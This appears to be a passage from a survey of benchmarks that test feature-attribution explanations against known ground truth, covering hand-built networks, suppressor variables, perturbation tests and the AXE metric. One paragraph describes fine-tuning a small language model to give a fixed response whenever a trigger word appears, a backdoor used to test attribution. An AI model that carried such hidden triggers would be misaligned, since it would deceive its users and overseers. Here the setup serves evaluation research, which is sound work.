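A method passed the test if its F1 score against the ground truth was at least 0.5. DeepSHAP approximates Shapley values by passing differences from a baseline back through the network. Extremal perturbation searches for a mask that preserves the output, and IBA adds noise inside the network to identify the information the network needs.

| Method | Setting | Result |
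|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | All coloured pixels, sign ignored | Pass |
| DeepSHAP | Positive or negative pixels separately | Fail |
| Integrated gradients, occlusion | Black baseline | Fail |
| Integrated gradients, occlusion | Background colour as baseline | Pass |
| LIME | Image divided by the Felzenszwalb algorithm | Fail |
| LIME | Image divided by Quickshift | Pass at 0.5, fail at 0.6 |
| LIME | Image divided by SAM, a large segmentation network | Pass at 0.5 and 0.6 |
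| Grad-CAM, IBA, extremal perturbation | Positive pixels only, smoothed mask | Pass |

DeepSHAP found the right pixels but often got the sign of their contribution wrong. The results for integrated gradients and occlusion depended on a difference between black and very dark grey that a person would hardly notice.

Some of these results also reflect the design of the images. LIME gives one score to a whole segment, and only half of the pixels in a patch carry its colour. Even if LIME outlines every patch perfectly, its precision is about 0.5 and its F1 score about 0.67. Grad-CAM, IBA and extremal perturbation produce coarse maps, and Zhang and colleagues smoothed the mask to allow for this, which made the test easier for these methods.

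### Why perturbation tests failed

The colour counter simply ignores colours it was not built to detect, whereas a trained network may react to an unfamiliar input in unpredictable ways. To imitate this, Zhang and colleagues added channels that respond to any colour other than the four targets and the background:

$$R(r,g,b) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(1 - \sum_i C_i(r,g,b)\Bigr),$$

where the sum includes a detector for the background colour. These channels have random connections to the accumulator, so an unfamiliar colour disturbs the counts.

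They then used this network to check three common tests of faithfulness. Deletion replaces the highest-scoring pixels first and records how quickly the class probability falls. Insertion starts from a blank image and adds pixels back. Sensitivity-N replaces random sets of $N$ pixels and checks whether the change in output matches their total attribution. All three used black as the replacement colour. Turning an irrelevant background pixel black activates the extra channels and can change the prediction, so the tests can rate the pixel as important.

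Zhang and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods by each test and compared each ranking with the ground-truth ranking. They report that the extra channels reduced the rank correlation from 0.42 to 0.02 for insertion, from 0.61 to 0.47 for deletion and from 0.81 to 0.65 for Sensitivity-N. They conclude that perturbation tests are unreliable.

The listed ranks don't reproduce these figures. The correlations calculated from those ranks fall from 0.76 to −0.36, from 0.67 to −0.19 and from 0.43 to 0.02. The reference ranking also changes, because it uses all coloured pixels for the network without the extra channels but only the positive ones for the network with them. Deletion put the eight methods in the same order for both networks, so the fall in its correlation comes entirely from the change in the reference ranking. The order under insertion changed mainly because DeepSHAP moved from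 first place to last. The experiment clearly shows how an unfamiliar replacement colour can mislead a test, but not how much it usually distorts a ranking.

### Concepts that count only in certain places

In the colour counter, a pixel has the same effect wherever it is. In *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods* (2023), Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev built convolutional networks whose output depends on where a pattern appears. The input images contain a 3×3 grid of small patterns, called concepts. One class requires a concept at a particular position, another requires it at exactly one of two positions, and another requires it to be absent from four positions.

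Logical operators are easy to build from units whose output is limited to the range 0 to 1. If $\mathrm{clip}(z)$ denotes this limiting, then

$$a \text{ AND } b = \mathrm{clip}(a+b-1), \quad a \text{ OR } b = \mathrm{clip}(a+b), \quad \text{NOT } a = \mathrm{clip}(1-a).$$

Brandt and colleagues compute the ground truth for each pixel by tracing influence backwards from the class score. AND and NOT pass their full influence to each input, while OR divides its influence among the active inputs. Brandt and colleagues then multiply the influence that reaches the pattern detectors by the detectors' weights.

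The successor to this benchmark also covers vision transformers. Brandt, Strisciuglio and colleagues (2027), in *BEAM*, which they presented at a conference in August 2026, report four findings:

- Methods explain positively and negatively contributing pixels with unequal accuracy.
- They highlight every instance of a concept even when only some instances contribute to the output.
- They explain non-linear relationships between input and output incorrectly.
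- They don't show that an input belongs to a class because a feature is absent.

The second finding matters most for anyone using a heatmap to locate evidence. The 2023 networks show how the error arises in Grad-CAM. Suppose the class score is $y = A_1$, where $A_1, \dots, A_9$ are the outputs of a concept detector at nine positions, and the concept appears at positions 1 and 4. The gradient is 1 at position 1 and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM averages this gradient over the nine positions and multiplies the full feature map by the result, so positions 1 and 4 both get a score of 1/9. The later layers ignore position 4, but the averaging removes that information. If the heatmap were judged against a mask covering every instance of the concept, this incorrect map would get a good score.

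Absence causes a different problem. If a class requires both $a$ and $b$ to be absent, the unit that computes "$a$ OR $b$" is inactive when both are zero. Many methods pass nothing back through an inactive unit, so the positions that the network used receive no attribution. Hesse and colleagues addressed this kind of encoded absence by computing attributions on pictures of other classes.

An "exactly one of two" rule requires one feature to be present and the other absent. Brandt and colleagues argue that when $a$ is present and $b$ is absent, a correct map should show both. In 2023, only deconvolution, LIME and KernelSHAP (a sampling version of SHAP) did so, and only partly. Deconvolution highlighted $b$ because $b$ would also satisfy "$a$ OR $b$", not because its absence was required.

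In the 2023 results, guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad also did worse on negatively contributing pixels than on positively contributing ones. On a score similar to precision, both reached about 0.70 for positive pixels but only 0.44 and 0.47, respectively, for negative ones. Integrated gradients generally did best, although its black baseline is better suited to classes that require a concept than to classes that forbid one.

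### Unit tests for explanations

*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea of software unit tests to attribution methods. It pairs small hand-built networks with tables of synthetic data, so that each pair tests a single behaviour, such as a weighted sum or a feature that cancels another. Lee, Wong and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on the same data. The table shows the mean squared error of the attributions, first for the hand-built network and then for the trained one.

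| Method | Weighted sum | Cancelling features | Interacting features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | 0.000 / 0.006 | 0.175 / 0.108 | 0.000 / 0.124 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 / 0.003 | 0.175 / 0.060 | 0.000 / 0.084 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 / 0.002 | 0.470 / 0.574 | 0.128 / 0.131 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.000 / 0.001 | 0.055 / 0.068 | 0.073 / 0.074 |

Errors were usually larger for the trained networks. Lee and colleagues expected this, because an imperfect trained network may not follow the ground truth. But the gradient methods did much worse on the hand-built network when features cancelled. The cancellation sets the gradients of that network's hidden units to zero, so neither feature gets credit. Lee and colleagues suspect that a trained network spreads the cancellation over many neurons, so some of the gradient remains.

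Not every error in the table is a mistake by the method. Even when the network's function is known exactly, someone has to decide how to divide credit between features that act together. Take $f(x, c) = x(1 - c)$ with $x = c = 1$, so that $c$ cancels $x$ and the output is 0. For cancelling features, Lee and colleagues remove $c$ first and then $x$, which gives

$$c:\ f(1,1) - f(1,0) = -1, \qquad x:\ f(1,0) - f(0,0) = 1.$$

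For interacting features, they remove $x$ first and then $c$:

$$x:\ f(1,1) - f(0,1) = 0, \qquad c:\ f(0,1) - f(0,0) = 0.$$

The same function fits both tests, because cancellation is an interaction in which $c$ switches the weight of $x$ from 1 to 0. A method that gives both features zero is therefore wrong in one test and right in the other. The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the features can be added and gives $x$ a score of 1/2 and $c$ a score of −1/2, so it has an error in both tests. The colour counter avoids this ambiguity before the softmax, because each pixel adds 1 to a count whatever the other pixels are.

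Hand-built networks are especially good at exposing faulty software. In one test, some features add the same amount to every class, so they can't affect the prediction. DeepLIFT should give them zero attribution, but its implementation in Captum, a widely used library, had an error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced the error to a normalisation step. The original DeepLIFT paper recommends applying this step to the scores before the softmax, but Captum applied it to the softmax outputs. Moving the step reduced the error to zero.

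XAI-Units also includes tests on trained networks, where the ground truth is again less certain. For one test, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of a small language model to give a fixed response whenever a prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle". Both versions responded correctly every time. A method that removes parts of the prompt one at a time gave the trigger word a score of 1.00 in the more aggressively fine-tuned version and 0.08 in the other. The same method can therefore score a trigger word very differently in two models that respond to it equally reliably.

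### Ground truth measured on the trained model

Instead of fixing the weights, researchers can measure how a trained network responds to removed parts, as in FunnyBirds. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extend this approach to other kinds of data in their September 2026 framework. If $S_j$ is one part of the input $x$, its importance is the fall in the network's output without that part:

$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j).$$

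They reduce the artificial birds to black-and-white silhouettes, which leaves 47 distinct species out of 50. They also turn each outline into a time series of distances from a central point to each point along the contour, so removing a wing changes a stretch of the series. A third task uses tables with three numerical features and a known formula for the label.

Since $g_j$ comes from the network itself, the network doesn't have to be accurate. The time-series classifier had an F1 score of only 0.63, but an explanation can still be right about why it made a mistake. By contrast, *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) scores explanations of trained networks against the formula that generated the labels, and therefore excludes every example the network gets wrong. But a network can answer correctly without following the formula. In two of the three tasks, the networks fitted all their training labels,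 including those that random noise had made wrong, but reached only about 85% on test data. They may have used irrelevant features to memorise the wrong labels, so an explanation that marks those features could be faithful.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues compared nine methods by how much their explanations overlapped with the ground truth, where 1 is a perfect match. No method exceeded 0.38 on the silhouettes. RISE was best on the time series, at 0.52. The plain gradient was best on the tables, at 0.98, and the next best method scored 0.78.

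The gradient's result follows largely from the definition of the ground truth. For the tables, an intervention lowers one feature by a single step of 0.01, and for such a small step

$$f(x) - f(x \setminus_j) \approx 0.01\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}.$$

The reference is therefore almost the same as the gradient. Integrated gradients measures the effect of moving a feature from zero to its actual value, so its lower score of 0.64 is due as much to measuring a different quantity as to being less accurate.

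The main concern with the silhouettes is that redundant parts get an importance of zero, as in FunnyBirds' single-deletion test. Brandt and colleagues' rule for OR would instead share the credit among the active parts. The silhouette method also gives every pixel in a part the same importance, so a correct map of a network that recognises a wing from its tip will match the reference poorly.

### Transformers that run a known algorithm

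Researchers who study how transformers work internally also need networks with known algorithms. Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues introduced in 2023, translates programs written in RASP into transformer weights. RASP is a small language whose operations match what transformer layers can do. One operation selects positions in the text, and Tracr turns this selection into an attention pattern. Another averages values over the selected positions. Operations on a single position become small feed-forward networks.

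A simple program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. Let $v_j = 1$ if token $j$ is an x, and $v_j = 0$ otherwise. An attention head that looks equally at all positions up to $i$ then computes

$$\frac{1}{i}\sum_{j=1}^{i} v_j.$$

The compiler guarantees that the transformer carries out the program, and the researcher knows which component computes each variable and where the network stores it. For attribution, the researcher also knows which tokens can affect the output, because changing any one of the $i$ tokens from x to something else, or from something else to x, changes the fraction. However, compiled networks have unusually sparse weights and store each variable in its own space, whereas trained networks often mix several variables in the same neurons.

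InterpBench, a 2024 benchmark by Gupta and colleagues, uses gradient descent to produce more natural weights. The researchers start with a circuit, a diagram of the variables an algorithm computes and how they depend on one another, and assign each variable to a component of the transformer. They then train the network to meet three conditions:

1. It gives the right output.
2. If they copy an assigned component's activation from a run on one input into a run on another, the output changes as it would if they copied the corresponding variable in the algorithm.
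3. Copying the activation of a component outside the circuit leaves the output unchanged.

This guarantee is weaker than Tracr's, because it holds only as far as training succeeds and only for the kinds of input the researchers test. It also doesn't determine how a component computes its variable from the input. Suppose one component must represent "the image contains a square". If every square in the data has ordinary corners, a component that detects one corner meets all three conditions. InterpBench can therefore reliably identify which components matter while leaving it uncertain which pixels do.

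### How far the results apply to trained networks

The main objection to hand-built networks is that nobody uses them in practice. A designer writes one tidy algorithm into the weights, whereas a trained network may combine many partial ones. Zhang and colleagues note that one of their networks has 17 layers and about 675,000 parameters, similar in scale to a small ResNet, but size doesn't make its computation typical. They acknowledge this limitation, as do Lee and colleagues. For the cancelling features, integrated gradients had almost three times the error on the hand-built network, so the limitation can matter.

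Zhang and colleagues reply with an argument about what developers claim for their methods. Most attribution methods are supposed to work for any network in a broad class $\mathcal{F}$, such as all convolutional classifiers. If $M(A, f)$ measures how faithful method $A$ is on network $f$, and $\gamma$ is the lowest acceptable score, the claim is

$$M(A, f) \ge \gamma \quad \text{for every } f \in \mathcal{F}.$$

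A single network in the class that scores below $\gamma$, however artificial, refutes the claim that all of them score at least $\gamma$. A score of $\gamma$ or higher shows only that the network tested isn't a counterexample.

AttributionLab's own results show that passing a test on one network can be weak evidence that an attribution method will work on another. Another of its networks counts white pixels on a black background and outputs the remainder after dividing by 30. DeepSHAP and integrated gradients had nearly perfect precision and recall on almost all of this network's images. On the colour counter, DeepSHAP confused positive and negative pixels, and integrated gradients failed with the same black baseline that had worked for the white-pixel counter.

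The argument is logically sound, but it refutes only the universal claim. A developer can respond that the method is meant for networks produced by ordinary training, in which case a failure on a hand-built network counts against the method only if trained networks behave similarly in the relevant respect. A failure also applies only to the settings tested. Integrated gradients failed on the colour counter with a black baseline but passed with the background colour as the baseline. In practice, though, users of a trained network don't know which baseline is right.

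A failure is more informative when researchers can explain its cause and find the same cause in trained networks. Grad-CAM averages gradients over positions in every network, so its inability to distinguish instances of the same concept doesn't depend on how Brandt and colleagues chose their weights. The failure of gradient methods on cancelling features depends more on how the network cancels them.

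Several designs make the test networks more like ordinary ones. AttributionLab's uneven accumulator weights and reactions to unfamiliar colours imitate two features of trained networks, but the underlying algorithm remains simple. BEAM adds transformers. XAI-Units includes trained counterparts that show whether a result still holds after ordinary training, but their ground truth is uncertain. InterpBench keeps a known circuit while setting the weights by gradient descent. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues go furthest by letting the network learn freely, but they find out only how it responds to the interventions they chose.

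## Whether an explanation should match the data or the model

For a hand-built network, one mask can describe both the data and the model. After ordinary training, the data and the model may need different masks, so researchers have to decide which one an explanation should match. Most of the test designs described so far check explanations against the network. A research group in Berlin around Stefan Haufe, Rick Wilming and Benedict Clark argues that explanations should match the data instead. In their view, a feature marked as important should carry information about the label, because people who see it marked conclude that it does.

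### A feature that helps without being informative

Their argument starts from suppressor variables. A suppressor has no statistical relationship with the label, but it improves predictions when a model combines it with other features. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, give a minimal example. The label $z$ is +1 or −1, and the model receives two measurements,

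$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta,$$

where $\eta$ is noise that has nothing to do with the label. Anyone who sees only $x_2$ has to guess. The first measurement is useful but noisy. If $\eta$ follows a standard normal distribution, the sign of $x_1$ gives the right label 84% of the time. The best model subtracts the noise,

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 - x_2 = z,$$

and is always right.

An input with $z = 1$ and $\eta = 2$ has $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 2$. With zero as the baseline, integrated gradients, occlusion and the Shapley value all give $x_1$ a score of 3 and $x_2$ a score of −2. These scores describe the model's calculation correctly. But they do not mean that a high $x_2$ is evidence against the label +1, since $x_2$ has the same distribution for both labels.

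### The case for the data

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, give an example of an explanation that could mislead a doctor. Suppose a marker in the body indicates a disease, and its normal level differs between men and women although the disease is equally common in both. A model that uses the patient's sex can subtract the normal level for that sex and diagnose more accurately. A doctor who sees "sex" marked as important may then conclude that sex is associated with the disease or even causes it.

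To rule out such errors, they propose a condition that any important feature must meet. If $X_d$ is feature $d$ and $Y$ is the label, the important features must all belong to the set

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{dep}} = \{d : X_d \text{ and } Y \text{ are statistically dependent}\}.$$

In the example with two measurements, this set contains only $x_1$, although both measurements influence the model. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, so an explanation may leave out members of the set.

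The strongest reason for the condition is how people use explanations. When a heatmap for a model that predicts a neurological disease highlights a brain region, researchers usually discuss the region as a correlate of the disease. Suppressors also complicate the search for shortcuts. If half the photographs in every class carry a watermark, a good network may learn to subtract the watermark from the object beneath it. A developer who sees the watermark highlighted may suspect a shortcut and change a network that was working well. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about models that predict reoffending. A model that includes race or sex only to remove their influence from its other inputs may be fairer than one that leaves them out.

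*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) proposes that researchers define the problem an explanation should solve before they design and test methods to solve it. One method from this school, the linear activation pattern, scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. In the example, the scores are 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for the suppressor, $x_2$.

### The case for the model

An engineer who has to keep the same model running needs to know that it depends on $x_2$. If the second sensor fails and always reads zero, accuracy falls from 100% to 84%. If the sensor instead reads 2 units too high, the output becomes $z - 2$, which is negative for both labels, and the model is right only half the time. An explanation that gives $x_2$ a score of zero doesn't show this dependence.

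A standard based only on the data also can't distinguish between networks that use different parts of the same squares. A method could meet the standard without using the network at all, by correlating each feature with the label, and Wilming and colleagues include such a correlation among the methods they test. Meeting the standard therefore can't be enough for someone who wants to understand a network, though Wilming and colleagues can reply that they offer it as a minimum requirement and not a full definition.

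*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) states the opposing principle, called model relativism: a good test of explanations should not prefer the same explanation for every model. The paper finds violations especially common for images, where researchers often accept an explanation because it selects the "correct" region, whether or not the model used that region. Under model relativism, if a network uses one corner of a square, the explanation should mark that corner.

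### XAI-TRIS

The Berlin group's best-known test on images is *XAI-TRIS*, the benchmark of tetrominoes on noisy backgrounds that *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* later reused. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, define four tasks with two classes each. Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *EXACT*, describe them as follows:

| Task | What distinguishes the classes |
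|---|---|
| Linear | A T-shape near the top left or an L-shape near the bottom right, added to the background |
| Multiplicative | The same shapes in the same places, but multiplied with the background |
| Translations and rotations | A T or an L anywhere in the image, turned by a multiple of 90 degrees |
| XOR | Both shapes appear in every image, with the same sign in one class and opposite signs in the other |

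Each task comes with three kinds of background, which makes twelve problems. The first is white noise, whose pixels are independent. The second is smoothed noise, whose pixels are correlated, so a background pixel can help a network estimate and subtract the noise on a nearby tetromino. Such a background pixel is called a suppressor. The third is ImageNet photographs. The ground truth consists of the tetromino pixels. For the linear and multiplicative tasks, it includes the positions of both shapes, because the absence of one is as informative as the presence of the other.

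Clark and colleagues tested 16 attribution methods on three network architectures. They compared the resulting maps with baselines that don't depend on the network, such as random maps and edge-detection filters. In the 2024 journal version, they report that popular methods often did not do significantly better than these baselines. Explanations also differed greatly between architectures.

Some of these failures might come from networks that used only part of a tetromino. The Berlin group recognises the problem. According to *EXACT*, a model may use only a subset of the marked pixels, and this "must be considered equally correct". The benchmark has three scores, and they differ in how well they allow for this:

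- **Precision** here is the same as rank accuracy in CLEVR-XAI, which compares the mask with an equal number of top-scoring pixels.
- **Earth mover's distance (EMD)** treats the map as a pile of earth and measures how far it has to move to cover the mask evenly. The score is 1 minus the average distance divided by the longest distance in the image.
- **Importance mass accuracy (IMA)** is the same as mass accuracy in CLEVR-XAI, the share of attribution inside the mask.

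In the linear task, each shape has four blocks of 8×8 pixels, so the mask covers 512 of the 4,096 pixels, ignoring a slight blur at the edges. Suppose a network checks only whether the T is present, which is enough to give the label. A correct map marks the 256 pixels of the T. Its precision is about 0.53 if the remaining pixels tie and we choose among them at random. If the network uses only one block of the T, the precision of a correct map falls to 0.22, not far above the 0.125 of a random map. EMD also penalises the map of the T, because half of its attribution must move across the image to the L. A random map already covers both corners and can do as well or better. The IMA of both correct maps is 1.

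Partial use of the pattern could therefore explain low precision and low EMD scores, but not a low IMA. A low IMA means that the map marks pixels outside the mask, which isn't always an error of the method. With a smoothed background, a network can predict better by using suppressors, and a faithful map shows them. When the shapes move, a network may also need the empty pixels beside a block to tell a T from an L. A low IMA on the linear task with white noise would be the clearest evidence against a method, because there the mask contains every informative pixel and the background contains no suppressors.

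An edge detector scores well whenever the tetromino stands out, whatever the network does. If an attribution method scores no better than an edge detector, its score is no evidence that its map reflects the network, though the map may still do so. The differences between architectures are also ambiguous, because different networks may have learned different parts of the pattern.

The XOR task raises a problem for the data-based definition. A pixel of the T is brighter than the background in half of the images of each class and darker in the other half, so its value is independent of the label, as is the value of every other pixel. Under Wilming and colleagues' condition, no pixel in this task can be important, yet the benchmark marks all the pixels of both tetrominoes as important. The task with moving shapes has nearly the same problem, because both shapes have the same area and can appear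 almost anywhere.

A feature could count as important if it belongs to at least one *smallest* informative set, meaning a set of features that carries information about the label when no smaller subset of it does. In the XOR task, a pixel from the T and a pixel from the L form such a set, because together they carry information that neither has alone. In the suppressor example, $x_1$ is informative by itself, so no smallest informative set contains $x_2$. This definition would work better than calling a feature important if it adds information once the other features are known. That would count suppressors as important, since $x_2$ adds information about the label once $x_1$ is known.

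*EXACT* collects these tasks and others on a platform where developers can submit a method for automatic scoring. One planned dataset uses brain scans from 1,007 healthy adults, with three to five artificial lesions added to each image. The network must classify the lesions as round or irregular. All the lesions in an image are of the same type, so a network can give the right answer from just one, but the ground-truth mask covers them all. Only the IMA metric fully avoids penalizing an explanation for leaving out lesions the network did not use.

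### Watermarks that mean nothing

In *Feature salience*, Clark and colleagues used photographs instead of synthetic shapes to test whether an explanation that highlights a watermark shows that the network has learned to rely on it. They made three versions of a dataset of 4,800 cat and 4,800 dog photographs. In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the balanced version, half of each class had it, so it did not predict the label. The third version had no watermarks. They trained 25 convolutional networks on each version, using five splits of the data and five random starting points. The table gives the average AUC for telling dogs from cats.

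| Training data | Tested on confounded | Tested on balanced | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

Only the networks trained on confounded data had learned to use the watermark as a sign of a dog. Clark and colleagues computed maps with five methods: integrated gradients, deconvolution, a gradient-based version of SHAP and two versions of LRP. They divided the average importance of a watermark pixel by the average importance of a pixel in the whole image. On images with the watermark, this ratio was around 2 for networks from all three versions. Since the watermark covers 1,983 of 16,384 pixels, a ratio of 2 means it receives about 24% of the total importance. On the same images without the watermark, the ratio was around 1.

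The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio, depending on the method, while the type of training data (confounded or balanced) explained only 2% to 3%. The ratio was consistently higher for networks trained on confounded data, but the difference was far too small for a user to notice.

Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mainly reflect salience, meaning how much a structure stands out in the image. As evidence, they inverted the colour encoding, so that dark pixels had high values and bright ones low values. The pictures contained the same information and the networks performed just as well, but with the SHAP variant and one version of LRP, the watermark lowered the ratio instead of raising it. A second experiment, with 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, changed the brightness of whole images. Every method except deconvolution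 assigned more importance to the lightness channel when images were brighter, whatever the network had learned.

The results give good reason not to treat a bright patch on a heatmap as evidence of a shortcut, but they are weaker evidence that the maps are unfaithful. Integrated gradients multiplies the average gradient of a pixel by its distance from the baseline, which is zero by default. Zero is black in the normal encoding and white in the inverted one, so the same pixel gets a different score because it is compared with a different color. Watermarks also lowered the AUC of the networks trained without them from 0.90 to between 0.85 and 0.87, so they did affect those networks' outputs. Clark and colleagues point out that the balanced networks may have been subtracting the watermark.

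The ratio also uses absolute values, so two watermark pixels that contribute +1 and −1 add 2 to the importance despite having no net effect on the prediction. A confounded network, in which the watermark pushes the output towards "dog", might have stood out more clearly if the analysis had kept the signs. Adding the watermark to each image and comparing the change in each network's output with the watermark's attribution would test this directly.

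Clark and colleagues suggest that salience may also explain why Lapuschkin and colleagues saw the source tag in their heatmaps of horses. They may be right, but the heatmap isn't the only evidence for that shortcut, because cutting out the tag and pasting it onto an image of a car changed the classifier's output. Salience is also a concern in benchmarks with planted evidence. If an artificial lesion is much brighter than the tissue around it, an explanation method can find it without reflecting anything the network has learned.

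### Deleting and inserting pixels

Researchers who want to judge an explanation by how well it matches the model often use deletion and insertion tests instead of masks. They average the network's confidence over all the steps of a test. A low average is good for deletion, because it means the confidence fell early, and a high average is good for insertion.

Redundant evidence affects the two tests differently. For example, a picture of a square might be divided into 100 patches, four of which contain a corner, and a network might have a confidence of 1 if it sees any corner and 0 otherwise. One map marks all four corner patches, while another marks only one and leaves the other 99 patches in random order.

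| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| All four corners | 0.03 | 1 |
| One corner | 0.75 | 1 |

The map with one corner correctly shows a sufficient subset, and it gets a perfect score on insertion. It scores very poorly on deletion, because the other three corners keep the confidence at 1 until they happen to be deleted too. Neither result is wrong, but reporting only one of the tests means choosing which kind of explanation scores better.

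Unfamiliar inputs can create evidence as well as remove it. Suppose a network recognises squares by a right-angled corner, and a researcher blacks out a small square patch in the middle of a white circle. The network may switch to "square" because the hole has four right angles, which makes the middle of the circle look crucial. Insertion can also mislead if the first patch shown comes from the centre of a white square, because the patch itself forms a small white square on a black background. The network recognises it immediately, so a map that marks the centre gets a perfect score even though the network never used the centre of the original picture. The hand-built networks that reacted to unfamiliar colours showed the same weakness.

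Some tests of this type can give a high score to a map with no content. Average Drop multiplies the image by the map and measures how much the network's confidence falls. A map of all ones leaves the image unchanged and gets the best possible score. Domeniconi and colleagues also tried a map with the value 0.5 everywhere except at two pixels, which mostly just dims the image. On 1,000 ImageNet images, it scored about as well as real attribution maps. ROAD, which blends the altered pixels with their surroundings to make them less conspicuous, gave this map a low score.

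Baer (2026), in *xaitimesynth*, notes that the results of such tests depend on implementation details and can differ systematically between classes. A default class would produce such a difference. If a network outputs "circle" whenever it detects no corner, deleting parts of a circle may not change the output, however good or bad the map is. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert and colleagues, 2024) also found that different metrics seem to measure different properties of a map, and that results on one dataset don't necessarily hold for another.

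The Berlin group has a further objection, which is that deletion rewards suppressors. Wilming and colleagues work this out for two features with correlated Gaussian noise. They remove a feature by setting its weight to zero and measure the increase in the squared error. For the suppressor this is

$$w_1^2\, c^2 s_1^2,$$

where $w_1$ is the model's weight for the informative feature, $s_1$ is the standard deviation of that feature's noise, and $c$ is the correlation between the noise in the two features. The suppressor therefore counts as important whenever the noise is correlated. Shuffling the suppressor's values between examples, as in permutation importance, doubles the figure. For someone who wants to know what the model uses, this is the right result.

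### Retraining after removal

One way to deal with unfamiliar inputs is to remove the highest-scoring pixels from every training and test image and train a new network. Similarly, Amara and colleagues fine-tuned networks on graphs with deleted edges.

Retraining on images has the same limitation as fine-tuning on graphs. If the original network uses only the top left corner of each square, the retrained network can learn to use another corner and still be 100% accurate, so a map that correctly highlights the top left corner looks worthless.

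Blacking out the part of an image that an explanation marks can reveal the label through the shape of the hole. For example, if the explanation marks an entire dog and the researcher blacks it out, a new network can predict the label from the hole's outline.

Although retraining measures information in the data, it doesn't satisfy the Berlin group's condition either. In the example with two measurements, a model retrained without $x_2$ reaches 84% instead of 100%, so the suppressor still counts as important. Retraining measures the information a feature adds to the others, while $\mathcal{F}_{\text{dep}}$ depends on the information the feature carries by itself.

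### Predicting the model from the marked features

Rawal and colleagues try to judge explanations against the model without altering inputs. They object that tests based on small random changes to inputs rest on the same assumptions as the explanation methods. LIME, for instance, fits a linear model to the network's responses near an input, so a test of how well an explanation predicts those responses will favour LIME. They therefore require a score that does not depend on how the model behaves away from real data.

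Their test, AXE, is for tables of data and works in four steps:

1. For one input, take the $n$ features that the explanation ranks highest.
2. Find the $k$ other inputs in the dataset that are most similar in those features, ignoring all others.
3. Use the model's predictions for these neighbours to guess its prediction for the original input.
4. Repeat this for every input. The score is the share of correct guesses.

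Rawal and colleagues illustrate this with four clusters of points centred at $(\pm 2, \pm 2)$ and a model that predicts 1 whenever the first feature is positive. If the explanation marks the first feature, the neighbours share the model's prediction and the score is about 1. If it marks the second, the neighbours come from both sides of the boundary and the score is about 0.5. A test that shifts the first feature slightly shows no effect, because the point (2, 2) is too far from the boundary.

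In their main experiment, Rawal and colleagues used models built to hide discrimination. Each model decided by race or sex on real data but behaved differently on the artificial inputs that LIME or SHAP generates, so that those methods would mark a harmless feature as important instead. The experiment compared explanations that named the protected feature with explanations that named the harmless one, in ten settings based on credit and crime data. AXE scored the explanations that named the protected feature higher in all ten, at 0.96 to 1.00 against 0.68 to 0.77. A test that altered the most important feature failed in three settings, and one that altered the unimportant features failed in seven.

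This is strong evidence that AXE can resist an attack that relies on artificial inputs, but it handles redundant evidence much worse. Suppose two features are identical in every row of the table and the model uses only one of them. The neighbours are the same whichever feature the explanation marks, so an explanation that names the unused copy gets the same score as the correct one. The corners of a square pose the same problem. If every square in the data has four corners, each corner predicts the network's answer perfectly, and real data can't show which one the network uses. Finding out requires removing a corner, which creates the kind of input that AXE avoids.

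A follow-up, *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026), applies AXE to sets of models that perform about equally well. It reports that AXE again detected every misleading explanation, and that comparison with a fixed ground truth hides differences between such models. However, the only information AXE uses about a model is its predictions on the dataset. If two models make identical predictions on that dataset, a given explanation must get the same score for both, even if it is true of one and false of the other. AXE can therefore reject an explanation that names a less predictive feature, but it can't identify which of several equally predictive features a model uses.

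AXE also treats suppressors much as the Berlin group does. When $n = 1$, marking $x_2$ gives a score of about 0.5, since the noise alone doesn't predict the output of $x_1 - x_2$. Marking $x_1$ gives a score of up to 0.84. The model weights both features equally, so AXE measures how well a feature predicts the output rather than how much the output depends on it.

### When the two standards disagree

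A scientist searching brain scans for signs of a disease wants to know which features carry information about the label, while an engineer trying to find out what would make a network fail wants to know which features affect its output. The table compares these two sets of features for a network that uses one corner of a square, where each corner is a feature, and for the model $x_1 - x_2$.

| What the explanation marks | Judged by the model | Judged by the data |
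|---|---|---|
| The corner that the network uses | Correct | Acceptable |
| The other three corners, which it ignores | Wrong | Acceptable |
| The noise measurement $x_2$ | Correct | Wrong |
| Background noise that the network ignores | Wrong | Wrong |

The map of a single corner meets both standards, because the condition on the data doesn't require an explanation to mark every informative feature. It fails only under a score that requires full coverage. The standards conflict on a map of the whole square, which includes informative parts that the network ignores, and on a map that marks a suppressor.

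Researchers can measure both properties instead of choosing between the standards. Clark and colleagues point out that combining a trained model with a statistical test of each feature can separate informative features the model uses, informative features it doesn't use, suppressors and irrelevant features. This would help both the clinician and the engineer by showing that the model uses "sex" even though sex isn't a sign of the disease. Testing features one at a time would still misclassify all the pixels in the XOR task as suppressors, because they affect the model's output but each one alone is independent of the label.
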